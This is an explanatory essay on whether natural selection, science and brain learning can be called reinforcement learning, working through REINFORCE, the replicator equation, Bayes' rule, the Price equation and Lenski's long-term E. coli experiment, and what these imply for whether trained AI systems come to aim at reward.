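# Whether evolution, science and brain learning are all reinforcement learning, and what follows for AI goals

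## What reinforcement learning is and how widely the term is used

In reinforcement learning, a numerical signal called the reward changes how likely a learner is to act in a given way. The term is used mainly in computer science, where it covers the methods behind programs that taught themselves backgammon and Go, and much of the later-stage training of today's language models. Psychologists wrote about "reinforcement" in animals from the 1920s, and engineers adopted the term "reinforcement learning" in the 1960s.

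Several other processes broadly resemble reinforcement learning. Natural selection makes traits more common when their bearers leave more offspring, scientists keep theories that predict well, and brains strengthen connections that led to good outcomes. Some writers therefore call all of these reinforcement learning, and some draw conclusions from this about what goals AI systems will have. How far those conclusions hold depends a good deal on what the term means when it is applied this widely.

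The answer also depends on distinguishing between a score, a reward and an aim. A score is any quantity that determines which variants persist or grow stronger, whether or not anything measures it. A reward is a score that a learner receives as a signal. An aim is an outcome that a system itself represents, or reliably works towards in both familiar and new circumstances. For example, a sieve has a score, which is grain size, but no reward or aim.

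### The parts of a reinforcement learner

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls whatever learns and makes decisions the "agent", and everything outside the agent that it interacts with the "environment". The agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a new situation, or state, and a reward. The boundary between agent and environment need not be the boundary of a physical body. For example, a controller that monitors a robot's battery can be an agent, with the rest of the robot as part of its environment.

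A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that keeps an internal state and passes it to the policy, which picks the action. The policy may be a small table or a neural network with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers). It determines how the agent behaves at a given time, and learning means changing the policy.

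Rewards usually arrive over many steps, so the theory needs a total. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A robot that earns nothing for two steps and then 10, with γ = 0.9, has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect on average from there, given its policy. A charging station may pay a rubbish-collecting robot no reward at all and still have a high value, because a charged robot goes on to collect more rubbish. The environment hands over rewards directly, whereas the agent has to estimate values from experience.

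### The REINFORCE rule, worked for two buttons

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a family of rules for changing a policy, under the name REINFORCE. The plainest member is:

change in parameters = step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The reward and the step size, a small positive number, determine how far the parameters move.

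Take a learner with two buttons. The right one pays 3 and the left one pays 1, and the learner starts with no information about either. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and it presses the right button with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half when θ = 0. For this policy the gradient comes to 1 − p after a press on the right and −p after a press on the left. With a step size of 0.2, the first press has one of two effects:

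- After a press on the right, θ changes by 0.2 × 3 × 0.5 = +0.3, and p rises from 0.50 to about 0.57.
- After a press on the left, θ changes by 0.2 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.1, and p falls to about 0.475.

In the second result, the learner becomes more likely to press the worse button because any positive reward strengthens whatever action came before it. The better button becomes more likely on average only because its larger reward produces larger changes in θ. At θ = 0 the two presses are equally likely, so the average change is +0.1. The slope of expected reward gives the same number. Expected reward is 3p + (1 − p), its slope with respect to θ at this point is 0.5, and multiplying by the step size gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Williams proved that when all the parameters share one constant step size, the average change always equals the step size times the gradient of expected reward, so the learner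 follows the gradient on average without computing it.

Williams's full rule first subtracts a baseline from the reward, such as a running average of past rewards. With a baseline of 2, a press on the right gives 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.1 and a press on the left gives 0.2 × (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.1. Either press now moves the learner towards the better button, and the average change is the same as without the baseline. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which describes this full rule. The factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline, and the eligibility is the gradient.

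The reward affects the learner only by multiplying the change in θ. The trained policy is a single number, and no part of it represents the payoffs. If someone swapped the two payoffs, the learner would keep favouring the right button until enough new rewards had moved θ back. So reward can shape a learner that does not aim at reward. A much larger policy that included a model of where its rewards come from might well aim at reward, and the update rule alone doesn't determine whether a learner has that aim.

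Pressing a button brings a reward at once, but a game of chess brings one only at the end. Williams gives a version for delayed rewards, in which a single reward arrives after a whole episode and multiplies the sum of the gradients for every action along the way. A brilliant move and a blunder in a won game therefore get the same multiplier. Every unit in the network also receives the same number and uses it to adjust its own connections. Working out which earlier actions, or which parts of the system, were responsible for the result is called the problem of credit assignment. Estimating value is one remedy. If a player's estimated chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.4 straight after a move, the move is suspect, however the game turns out.

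### Selection and instruction

A reward is evaluative feedback, which grades an action without showing how to change it. Barto, a computer scientist who helped revive the field around 1980, contrasts this with supervised learning, in which a trainer supplies the right answers. The learner can then see which way to change from an error vector, which gives a separate correction for each part of its output. For an archer shooting in the dark, "six out of ten" is an evaluation, while "a hand's width too far left" is an instruction because it shows how to correct the next shot.

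*Associative Reinforcement Learning* describes the same gap in terms of alternatives. The signal shows how successful one output was, but not how successful the others would have been. Because the signal is also noisy, the agent has to try each output several times, and it must sometimes act to gain information instead of reward.

Treating evaluations as instructions fails even in simple cases. Suppose one button gives a reward on 10% of presses and another on 20%. A learner that took every failure as proof that the other button was correct would keep switching between them forever, since both buttons fail on at least 80% of presses.

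Learning by selection means producing variants, comparing their results and keeping the better ones. REINFORCE learns this way, even though its formula contains a gradient. That gradient shows how to change the learner's policy to make the last action more likely. Only the reward provides evidence about whether that change would be an improvement, and it takes an average over many random tries to find a reliable direction for changing the policy.

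Natural selection also works on existing variants. When a drought kills finches with shallow beaks, deep beaks become more common in the population, even though no individual bird's beak gets deeper. But unlike natural selection, a trial-and-error learner ties what worked to the situation in which it worked, so it can learn to press the right button under a green light and the left one under a red light. This makes its learning "associative". Reinforcement learning in its full form is both selective and associative, whereas supervised learning is only associative and natural selection is only selective.

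Genomes do encode plenty of behaviour that depends on the situation. But selection depends on how whole organisms reproduce, and it keeps no record of which response in which situation affected their reproduction.

### Three uses of the term

In its narrowest use, "reinforcement learning" means a family of algorithms. Murphy defines it as a class of methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions. The family includes REINFORCE and the many methods that learn values. An algorithm belongs if it has an agent, a policy, a reward signal, and an update that connects them. Natural selection does not belong, because a population of finches does not observe a state and choose an action, and no update rewrites a finch's genome according to how one of its actions turned out. Applied very strictly, this definition also excludes the brain, since nobody has shown that neurons run any of the published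 algorithms exactly as written.

In a wider sense, the term covers any learning from a reward signal. In the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say the task is to "use observed rewards to learn an optimal (or nearly optimal) policy". This defines a problem and leaves the method open. The chapter *Reinforcement Learning* in another textbook, the 2023 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, opens with a passage from "Reward is enough", a paper on how much of intelligence reward might explain. It then describes an agent that must work out what to do "given its goal of maximizing accumulated reward". The two-button learner fits this description even though it has no such goal inside it. The goal is part of the problem as the designer states it, and the trained agent may or may not come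 to share it.

If reinforcement learning is defined by the problem it solves, any method that solves that problem counts. In an earlier edition of the same textbook, the chapter *Learning to Act* includes evolutionary algorithms, which search possible policies for one with a high expected reward. Usage varies, and some computer scientists don't call evolutionary search reinforcement learning because it does not learn while it interacts. An evolutionary search for a good tic-tac-toe player might play a thousand games with one fixed player, record the share of wins, and then discard that player or copy it with small changes. The search doesn't use what happened during the games, so a winning player keeps all its rules, including those for positions that never came up.

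Natural selection can count as reinforcement learning in this second use only if we substitute inclusive genetic fitness for "reward" and a genome that grows into a body and brain for "policy". Inclusive genetic fitness counts an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. With these substitutions, Russell and Norvig's sentence is roughly true, although the word "observed" fits poorly. In an engineered evolutionary algorithm, a program adds up each candidate's reward and the search procedure uses the total, but nothing computes such a total for finches.

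A reward does not have to be a designer's stand-in for some richer purpose, so the absence of such a stand-in does not exclude natural selection. When a program learns Go from wins and losses, its reward represents nothing beyond winning, and everyone still counts this as reinforcement learning.

In its broadest sense, "reinforcement learning" covers any process that keeps what scored well. Natural selection qualifies, and so does science, if scientists really do keep the theories that predict best. Even a sieve qualifies, unless the definition also requires repeated variation, differential success and retention, the three ingredients of a selection process. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's phrase "selection by consequences" is similarly broad. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses "optimization" as the general word, and treats evolution, markets, firms, pain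 and reinforcement learning as cases of it at several nested levels. That seems the better word, because "reinforcement learning" used this broadly no longer implies a reward or even a learner.

Using the term this loosely causes problems. Interconnects' *Three seasons of RL* divides the term differently, into metaphor, tool and framework, and warns that researchers with different framings apply them to the same important problems. A developer facing calls for transparency can then reply that the problem was vaguely formulated, and avoid discussing the approach itself. Similarly, someone arguing about AI goals may show that evolution is reinforcement learning in the widest sense, then apply to it a result, such as Williams's theorem, that holds only for particular algorithms. It is safest to use the unqualified term only for learning in which a reward signal changes how likely a learner is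 to act in a given way, and to say so when a wider sense is meant.

### Six questions for every case

Whether a process is called reinforcement learning matters less than what parts it has, and six questions help identify those parts. Donald Michie's MENACE, a machine from the early 1960s, played tic-tac-toe using a matchbox for each position. Each box held beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made that move. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in play or removed some, depending on the result. The table uses the six questions to compare MENACE with the evolutionary search for a tic-tac-toe player.

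| Question | MENACE | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| What varies? | The move, through the draw of a bead | Whole players, through random changes to their rules |
| What scores it? | The result of one game | The share of many games won |
| What receives the score? | The boxes used in that game | The search procedure, never the player |
| How does credit reach the parts that earned it? | Roughly: good and bad moves in a won game both gain beads | It doesn't; a player stays or goes as a whole |
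| What persists? | The numbers of beads | The rules of the surviving players |
| Does anything have the score as its aim? | Nothing in the boxes | Nothing in a player that is only a table of moves |

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because the answer depends on whether the system is the policy at a single moment or the whole process that keeps revising it. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, the matchboxes would at first keep making three in a row, which is good evidence that the boxes as they stand do not aim to win. But over enough games, the boxes and the operator together would shift towards whatever now earned beads, and someone could fairly describe that as working towards the score in new circumstances.

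## One equation for a population, a learner and Bayes' rule

The resemblance between natural selection and trial-and-error learning is partly exact. Under certain conditions, the same equation describes how strains compete in a population, how a simple learner's choices shift on average, and how belief shifts between hypotheses under Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs in light of evidence. This is the best formal argument for calling evolution a kind of learning.

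### The replicator equation

Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978 as a model of biological populations. Economists later derived it from models of people imitating one another, and computer scientists derived it from learning algorithms, as Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) recount in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*. For each type i in a population:

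dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Here xᵢ is the type's share of the population, uᵢ is its payoff, and ū is the average payoff weighted by share. The left-hand side is the rate at which the type's share changes. The share grows if the type's payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below. Because xᵢ multiplies the right-hand side, growth builds on the existing share, like compound interest, and a type with a share of zero stays at zero.

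For organisms, the payoff is fitness, which may depend on how common the other types are, as when an aggressive strain thrives only among peaceful neighbours.

### One example, run three ways

Suppose two strains of bacteria, A and B, each make up half of a population. Each A cell leaves 0.6 surviving descendants on average, and each B cell leaves 0.4. A strain's share of the next generation is its current share times its payoff (its average number of surviving descendants), divided by the population's average payoff, which is 0.5. A's share becomes 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6, and B's becomes 0.4. The population also halves in size, but the shares depend only on relative payoffs, so payoffs of 6 and 4 would give the same result.

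Now suppose two hypotheses, A and B, seem equally likely, and a piece of evidence has probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.4 if B is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior belief in A by 0.6, which is called the likelihood, and divides by the overall probability of the evidence, again 0.5. Belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Harper's paper *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) matches the terms of evolution and inference: the population is the prior, fitness is the likelihood, average fitness is the overall probability of the evidence, and the next generation is the revised belief.

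The learner has two buttons and follows Cross's rule, named after the economist John Cross. Each press moves the chosen button's probability towards 1 by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the step size times the payoff, and the other button's probability falls so that the two still sum to 1. With a step size of 1, pressing A, which has a payoff of 0.6, raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Pressing B, which has a payoff of 0.4, raises B's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers A's to 0.3. The two presses are equally likely, so the average probability of A after one press is 0.55.

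| | Population | Bayes' rule | Cross learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 0.5 stands for | Share of strain A | Belief in hypothesis A | Probability of pressing A |
| What the payoff is | Surviving descendants | Probability of the evidence | Reward |
| Payoffs used in one step | Both | Both | Only that of the button pressed |
| After one step | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 or 0.3, average 0.55 |

The learner's average step is 0.05, half the population's step of 0.1. The algebra shows why. The learner presses A with probability x_A and then gains u_A(1 − x_A). It presses B with probability x_B and then loses u_B·x_A from the probability of A. On average the change is:

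x_A·u_A(1 − x_A) − x_B·u_B·x_A = x_A(u_A − ū)

The right-hand side of the replicator equation, x_A(u_A − ū), equals 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 here. The change over a generation is x_A·u_A/ū − x_A = x_A(u_A − ū)/ū, which is the same quantity divided by the average payoff, or 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. In continuous time, Harper treats this division as changing only how fast the shares move along their path, because average fitness is always positive.

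### When a single learner follows the equation

A learner's probability of A can land on 0.3 even though the average is 0.55. But if the steps are small, the random ups and downs mostly cancel. With a step size of 0.01, a hundred presses usually bring the probability to within a few hundredths of 0.55, the value the replicator equation gives after one unit of time.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that this holds generally in games, under certain conditions. A version of a learning model that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller published in the 1950s converges to the replicator equation as its steps become smaller and more frequent. In an earlier working paper, Börgers and Sarin found that when their conditions fail, learning is also affected by probability matching, the tendency to choose each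 option about as often as it pays off. Such a learner might go on pressing the worse of two buttons 40% of the time.

Cross's rule also originally required payoffs between 0 and 1, but Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, note that any bounded, non-negative payoffs work if the step size is small enough. They proved a theorem of the same kind for a slightly modified Cross learner. Over any fixed, finite time, the probability that the learner ends up far from the equation's path goes to zero as the step size does.

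The restriction to finite time matters because the long-run outcomes can differ. Starting from 50/50, A always takes over under the replicator equation. A Cross learner with a step size of 1 has about a 22% chance of pressing B every time, forever, because each press on B makes the next one more likely. Smaller steps make this less likely but still possible. Real populations can lose the better strain by bad luck too, but the replicator equation describes an infinite population, in which luck averages out.

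Three models that all turn into the replicator equation as the time step shrinks can behave differently when the step is large. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared a biological population, people who copy neighbours with higher payoffs, and a learning algorithm that gives each option a probability rising exponentially with its total past payoff. They used a simple game in which the payoff of each of two options falls as more players choose it. The population settled at every step size. The imitators settled, became unstable or behaved chaotically, depending on the step size and on where the equilibrium lay. Above a certain step size, the learning algorithm always became unstable and almost always chaotic. This happens because learners that react too strongly all switch to the less crowded option, overcrowd it and switch back.

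### Ordinary policy gradients and the change of metric

Cross's rule adjusts probabilities directly. The REINFORCE learner in the earlier two-button example instead adjusts a parameter θ, which determines its probability p of pressing the better button. With payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4, θ moves on average by 0.2 × p(1 − p), leaving aside the step size. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p moves at a speed of 0.2 × p²(1 − p)², whereas the replicator equation gives 0.2 × p(1 − p).

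At p = 0.5 the learner is four times slower than the equation, and a larger step size would make up the difference. But at p = 0.01 it is about a hundred times slower. A good action that the learner rarely tries therefore spreads much more slowly than a good strain that starts out rare.

The mismatch comes from how the two processes measure the size of a change. Ordinary gradient ascent treats equal changes in θ as equally large, even though raising θ by 1 moves p from 0.5 to 0.73 but only from 0.01 to about 0.027. The natural gradient uses a metric, or rule for measuring distance, based on how much the policy's probabilities change. In this example, that means dividing the gradient by p(1 − p). On average, θ then moves by a constant 0.2, and p follows the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the same result for softmax policies, which turn one adjustable number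 per action into a set of probabilities. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on learning in games, lists as a practical benefit that the resulting updates "are not weighted by the policy".

The difference also matters when two options earn equal reward. Under the replicator equation, their ratio never changes. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) that under ordinary gradient ascent on softmax weights, the ratio keeps shifting towards the option that started out more common for as long as worse options remain. So an early accident can determine which of two equally rewarded behaviours the learner comes to favour.

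Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model in which training works much like selection between strains. They first taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the underlying questions were identical. Training had changed the shares of the two policies but left the policies largely unchanged. The comparison with competing strains fits well here because the researchers built both strains into the model. The researchers do not expect natural failures to look much like this one.

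### Genes as players

The generational form of the replicator equation is a case of what computer scientists call the multiplicative weights algorithm. A player using this algorithm gives each option a weight, multiplies each weight after every round by 1 + ε × that option's payoff, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. *Making the most of potential* shows that as ε grows without limit, the 1 becomes negligible and the update converges to the one that took the bacteria to 60/40. The algorithm needs the payoff of every option after each round, including those the player did not choose. A population easily meets this requirement because all its variants are in the world at the same time.

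A population of bacteria that copy themselves whole behaves like one player choosing among genotypes. Sex complicates this, because it breaks up combinations of genes in every generation. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) treats each gene as a separate player. The player's options are the gene's variants, called alleles, and the probability of each option is that allele's frequency. All the players receive the same payoff.

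In this setting, under weak selection, the standard equations of population genetics become the multiplicative weights algorithm. Weak selection means that all fitness values lie within a small distance s of 1, and s corresponds to ε. An allele's score is the average fitness of its bearers across all the genetic partners it meets. For example, if bearers of an allele average 1.005 and the whole population averages 1, the allele goes from 20% to 20.1% in one generation. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, a 2012 preprint by the same authors, states the result strongly, saying "Evolution *is* multiplicative updates". Their proof assumes an infinite population that mates at random, organisms with one copy of each gene, generations that don't overlap, and no mutation.

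*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) both strengthened and deflated this result. The original proof assumed that selection is weak and that the alleles of different genes occur independently. But selection itself breaks this independence, because two alleles that work badly together become rarer as a pair. Meir and Parkes removed both assumptions and showed that allele frequencies still follow a version of the algorithm.

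But Chastain and colleagues had also concluded that the process maximises a particular quantity, the sum of accumulated fitness advantages and a measure of genetic diversity. Meir and Parkes showed that this holds whenever the population settles into any equilibrium, so it is not specific to sexual reproduction. (Whether selection maximises fitness is a separate dispute.) *Game changing mutation* adds that Chastain and colleagues had not shown that the population does settle. In *The Game Theory of Life* (Quanta Magazine, 2014), the biologist Nick Barton said he did not think the result provided the algorithm behind the diversity of life. That seems right, because a model without mutation can only reshuffle the alleles it starts with.

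### The Price equation and Frank's law

The Price equation, named after George Price, is broader still. It covers any change in an average. Let qᵢ be the share of type i and zᵢ a trait such as cell length. Let wᵢ be relative fitness, scaled to average 1, so that the new share is wᵢqᵢ. With a prime marking values in the next generation, the change in the average trait is:

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

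Adding and subtracting Σ q′ᵢzᵢ splits this into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the selection term. It raises the trait's average when fitter types have more of the trait. The other term, transmission, measures how far offspring differ from their parents. Suppose A cells are 3 micrometres long and B cells are 2, with relative fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8. In one generation, selection raises the average length by 0.1, from 2.5 to 2.6. If every daughter cell is also 0.1 shorter than its mother, the transmission term is −0.1 and the average stays at 2.5, although selection is as strong as before.

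Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, builds a general law of learning on this. The selection term equals the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness against the trait. For the bacteria, the variance is 0.25 and the slope is 0.4, and their product is again 0.1. Frank calls the slope a force f and the variance a metric M. With several traits, M becomes a table of their variances and covariances. The transmission term becomes a bias b, and random noise ξ completes the law:

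Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for whatever changes, whether traits or the parameters of a neural network. For natural selection, M is the variation in the population. Newton's method, a standard way to find the top of a curve, has the same form, with M computed from how sharply the curve bends. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, uses the same M in every direction. Adam, a popular refinement, adjusts M during training and adds momentum, which Frank counts as bias.

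Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis but rather a universal mathematical structure". The derivation supports this, because it uses only the definitions of an average, a covariance and a slope. The Price equation therefore also holds for a sieve, with grains in place of cells. Since no observation could conflict with the law, the fact that evolution and gradient descent both satisfy it is not evidence that they are alike in any other way.

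In *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), Frank traces the partition back to a simpler identity, the product rule. If z = bx, then Δz = bΔx + x′Δb. Economists use it to split wage gaps into parts, and demographers do the same with differences in death rates. Suppose one group averages 12 years of schooling and earns $2,000 for each year, while another averages 14 years and earns $1,500 for each. The second group earns $3,000 less, because its extra schooling adds $4,000 and its lower rate takes away $7,000. Nobody would say that a wage gap is learning, so sharing this algebra doesn't make a process a learner.

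The paper also makes a bolder comparison, between natural selection and backpropagation, the method that works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error. Frank argues that selection does something similar implicitly, since reproductive success changes the frequencies of the genes associated with it. Both do assign credit, but they obtain their slopes differently. Backpropagation calculates each connection's effect within one network, whereas selection depends on correlations across many organisms, so a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Frank adds that the partition is only descriptive. It can be used to identify causes only after someone decides what to hold fixed in the comparison.

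*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) gets closer to a claim that measurements could test. Biologists predict how average traits respond to selection with the Lande equation, an approximation that multiplies the slope of log fitness by the covariances among traits. Vanchurin treats those covariances as the metric of a curved space, which makes the Lande equation a form of gradient ascent. This step assumes that the population is spread as evenly as possible in every direction, as measured by that metric. The approach captures an important constraint, that selection can move a population only in directions in which it varies. Genomes can have around a billion sites, but their variation is often concentrated in the equivalent of about a hundred directions.

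Which learning algorithm evolution resembles then depends on how the metric relates to the random noise in evolutionary change. If the metric does not depend on the noise, evolution resembles stochastic gradient ascent. If it equals the noise covariance, evolution resembles the natural gradient, and if it varies with the square root of that covariance, evolution is more like Adam. Vanchurin leaves the answer open because nobody has measured this noise, which would require tracking genomes over many generations and separating selection from chance.

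### What the equation leaves out

The match between the three processes in the worked example is more specific than Frank's law, and it could have failed. Because of this match, a result about how shares change can carry over from one field to another if the conditions on payoffs, step size and time hold. But the equation leaves out much of what distinguishes the processes.

The equation takes the payoffs as given. A biologist could work out the bacteria's 0.6 afterwards by counting survivors, but no cell receives that number. The Cross learner can't update until it receives 0.6 as a reward. In Bayes' rule, 0.6 is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the evidence. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) connects the biological and Bayesian cases by defining fitness as a likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends on the environment. This translation is awkward in places. For example, a hypothesis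 that makes rain more probable must make dry weather less probable, whereas a strain can outgrow its rival in both wet and dry years.

Fitness can also depend on how common each type is, while the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how many people believe it. For this reason Akyıldız, in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), describes the replicator equation as more general than Bayes' rule. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) concludes that Bayesian updating is always an instance of the replicator equation but not the reverse, since many processes that follow the equation involve no inference.

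The equation doesn't produce new variants either. Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), describes Bayesian updating as natural selection without variation. Adding mutation breaks the match with Bayes' rule. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* restores the match by pairing mutation with prediction, the step in which a forecaster allows for how the world may have changed since the last observation. The formulas correspond, but a forecaster predicts using a model of how the world changes, while mutation is blind variation.

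The equation can also describe either one learner or many individuals. After a generation, 60% of the bacteria are A, but each cell either is A or isn't. In a learner, 0.6 would be the disposition of one individual, which could press either button next. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats the shares as the beliefs of a single agent and excess fitness as the rate at which evidence builds up. That is a legitimate use of the equation, but the agent is part of the interpretation, not of the equation itself.

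The equation also contains no aims. Like the two-button learner, a population that follows it responds only gradually when the payoffs swap. If A has reached 99% by then, the bacteria need 12 generations before B is in the majority. Someone who wanted the higher payoff and had heard about the swap would change buttons immediately, which the equation does not allow. Individual organisms may well have aims, but the payoffs already include the effects of those aims.

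### Methods that carry over

Those who stress the unity of these processes can reply that a shared form is useful even if it doesn't settle questions about aims. It explains why similar methods keep working in different fields and suggests new methods. Frank presents the force-metric-bias law as a basis for comparing and designing algorithms, and the proposal to pair mutation with prediction is partly meant to find better methods of statistical inference.

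Bauer and colleagues' work is good evidence for this reply. In games between several learners, plain Cross learning can't reliably settle on a mixed strategy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors in fixed proportions. The replicator equation explains this failure, since it has no mixed equilibrium in such games that attracts nearby strategies. Biologists' equations that include mutation can have one, so Bauer and colleagues added a mutation-like term to Cross's rule. The term exerts a small, constant pull towards a fixed mix of actions.

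They tested the new rule against three more complicated algorithms. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with nine moves, it was the only one that reliably approached the equilibrium. It was slower than the others in easier games. In matching pennies, a two-player guessing game, it took about 500,000 steps, and the others were 1.2 to 2 times as fast. In a three-player version of matching pennies, all four algorithms circled the equilibrium without reaching it. The replicator equation with mutation also accounts for this failure, because that game's equilibrium is unstable when mutation is weak.

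## Whether fitness is a reward in natural selection

The replicator equation takes each strain's payoff as given. In a real population, biologists have to estimate it by counting cells or offspring, and how they do this helps to show whether fitness is a reward or only a score. The longest-running laboratory experiment on evolution is a good test case because its populations are simple and researchers have measured their fitness in detail.

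### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from two strains that differed only in a harmless genetic marker. Every day a researcher transfers 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium, where the cells multiply about a hundredfold, over six or seven generations, until the glucose runs out. The cells do not exchange genes, so all the variation comes from new mutations (Lenski, 2017, *What is adaptation by natural selection?*). The experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and has since returned to Michigan (Michigan State University, 2025, *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU*), where it restarted in September 2025 at 82,000 generations (Barrick, 2025, *Return of the coli*).

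Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations. Thawed cells grow again, so a strain can compete against its own ancestors. To measure fitness, researchers mix two strains in one flask and count the cells of each before and after they grow. The marker makes this possible, because one strain forms red colonies on a special plate and the other forms white ones. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates:

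w = ln(final ÷ initial evolved cells) / ln(final ÷ initial ancestral cells)

Suppose the ancestor multiplies 21-fold in a day and the evolved strain multiplies 177-fold. The natural logarithms are 3.04 and 5.18, so the evolved strain's fitness is 5.18/3.04 = 1.70. Lenski reports that a typical population's fitness had risen by about 70% after 50,000 generations.

The gains have slowed but not stopped. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, in which fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. A curve that levels off at a ceiling had predicted a rise of 1.3%, while a power law, which has no ceiling, had predicted 3.9%. The power law, w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095, where w is fitness and t is the number of generations, gives a fitness of 1.72 at 60,000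 generations and only about 2.25 at a million.

The medium has also contained citrate from the start, to help the cells obtain iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but after about 31,000 generations, cells in one flask evolved the ability, and the flask became visibly cloudier. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, attribute the new ability to a duplicated stretch of DNA that switched on a gene for transporting citrate into the cell. The population grew several times larger, but cells that could not use citrate survived alongside the new type for some 10,000 generations. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability by generation 70,000.

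The six questions from the background section have these answers here:

| Question | Lenski's experiment |
|---|---|
| What varies? | Genomes, through mutation |
| What scores it? | How fast a cell's descendants multiply compared with the other cells in the flask |
| What receives the score? | Nothing in the flask; researchers calculate it afterwards |
| How does credit reach the parts that earned it? | Only through the spread or loss of whole genomes |
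| What persists? | The genomes of surviving cells |
| Does anything have the score as its aim? | Nothing in a cell represents outgrowing the others or works towards it |

### Fitness as a number worked out afterwards

The daily transfer takes 1% of the cells regardless of how well they grew. The populations would have evolved in the same way if nobody had ever run a competition to measure fitness. The standard test does not work on the citrate users, so Lenski and colleagues left that population out of their measurements, but the citrate users still spread through their flask.

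The number 1.70 is also an average over many cells of one type, whereas a single cell either divides or doesn't.

Researchers also have to choose a formula for fitness. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, objects to the ratio of logarithms because it involves dividing by zero when one strain stops growing. Kokko instead subtracts one logarithm from the other. For the strains that grew 177-fold and 21-fold, the difference is 2.13, so the evolved strain's numbers grew 8.4 times as much as the ancestor's. The same colony counts can therefore give a fitness advantage of 70% using the ratio or 740% using the difference.

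The two formulas can rank strains differently. Suppose mutant X doubles eight times while the original strain doubles six times, and in another flask mutant Y doubles five times while the original doubles three and a half times. X has the larger difference (2 against 1.5), but Y has the larger ratio (1.43 against 1.33). Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found such disagreements when they simulated competitions using growth data from real yeast mutants.

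Selection happens the same way whichever formula we use to summarize it. The cells multiply at their own rates, and the strains' shares change accordingly.

### How credit reaches genes

The bacteria have no counterpart to the gradient in REINFORCE, which adjusts each parameter separately. A cell copies its whole genome, so useful and useless mutations spread together.

Alexa Morton, who ran the daily transfers in Texas, described one case in 2024 on Barrick's website for the experiment. In a population that normally formed white colonies, about one colony in a hundred was red at 80,000 generations. About half were red at 80,500, and all 54 colonies were red at 80,767. Sequencing showed that a mutation had exactly reversed the marker that separated the two founding strains in 1988. The marker has no effect on growth in these flasks, so Morton concluded that the reversal had spread by hitchhiking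 with a beneficial mutation elsewhere in the genome.

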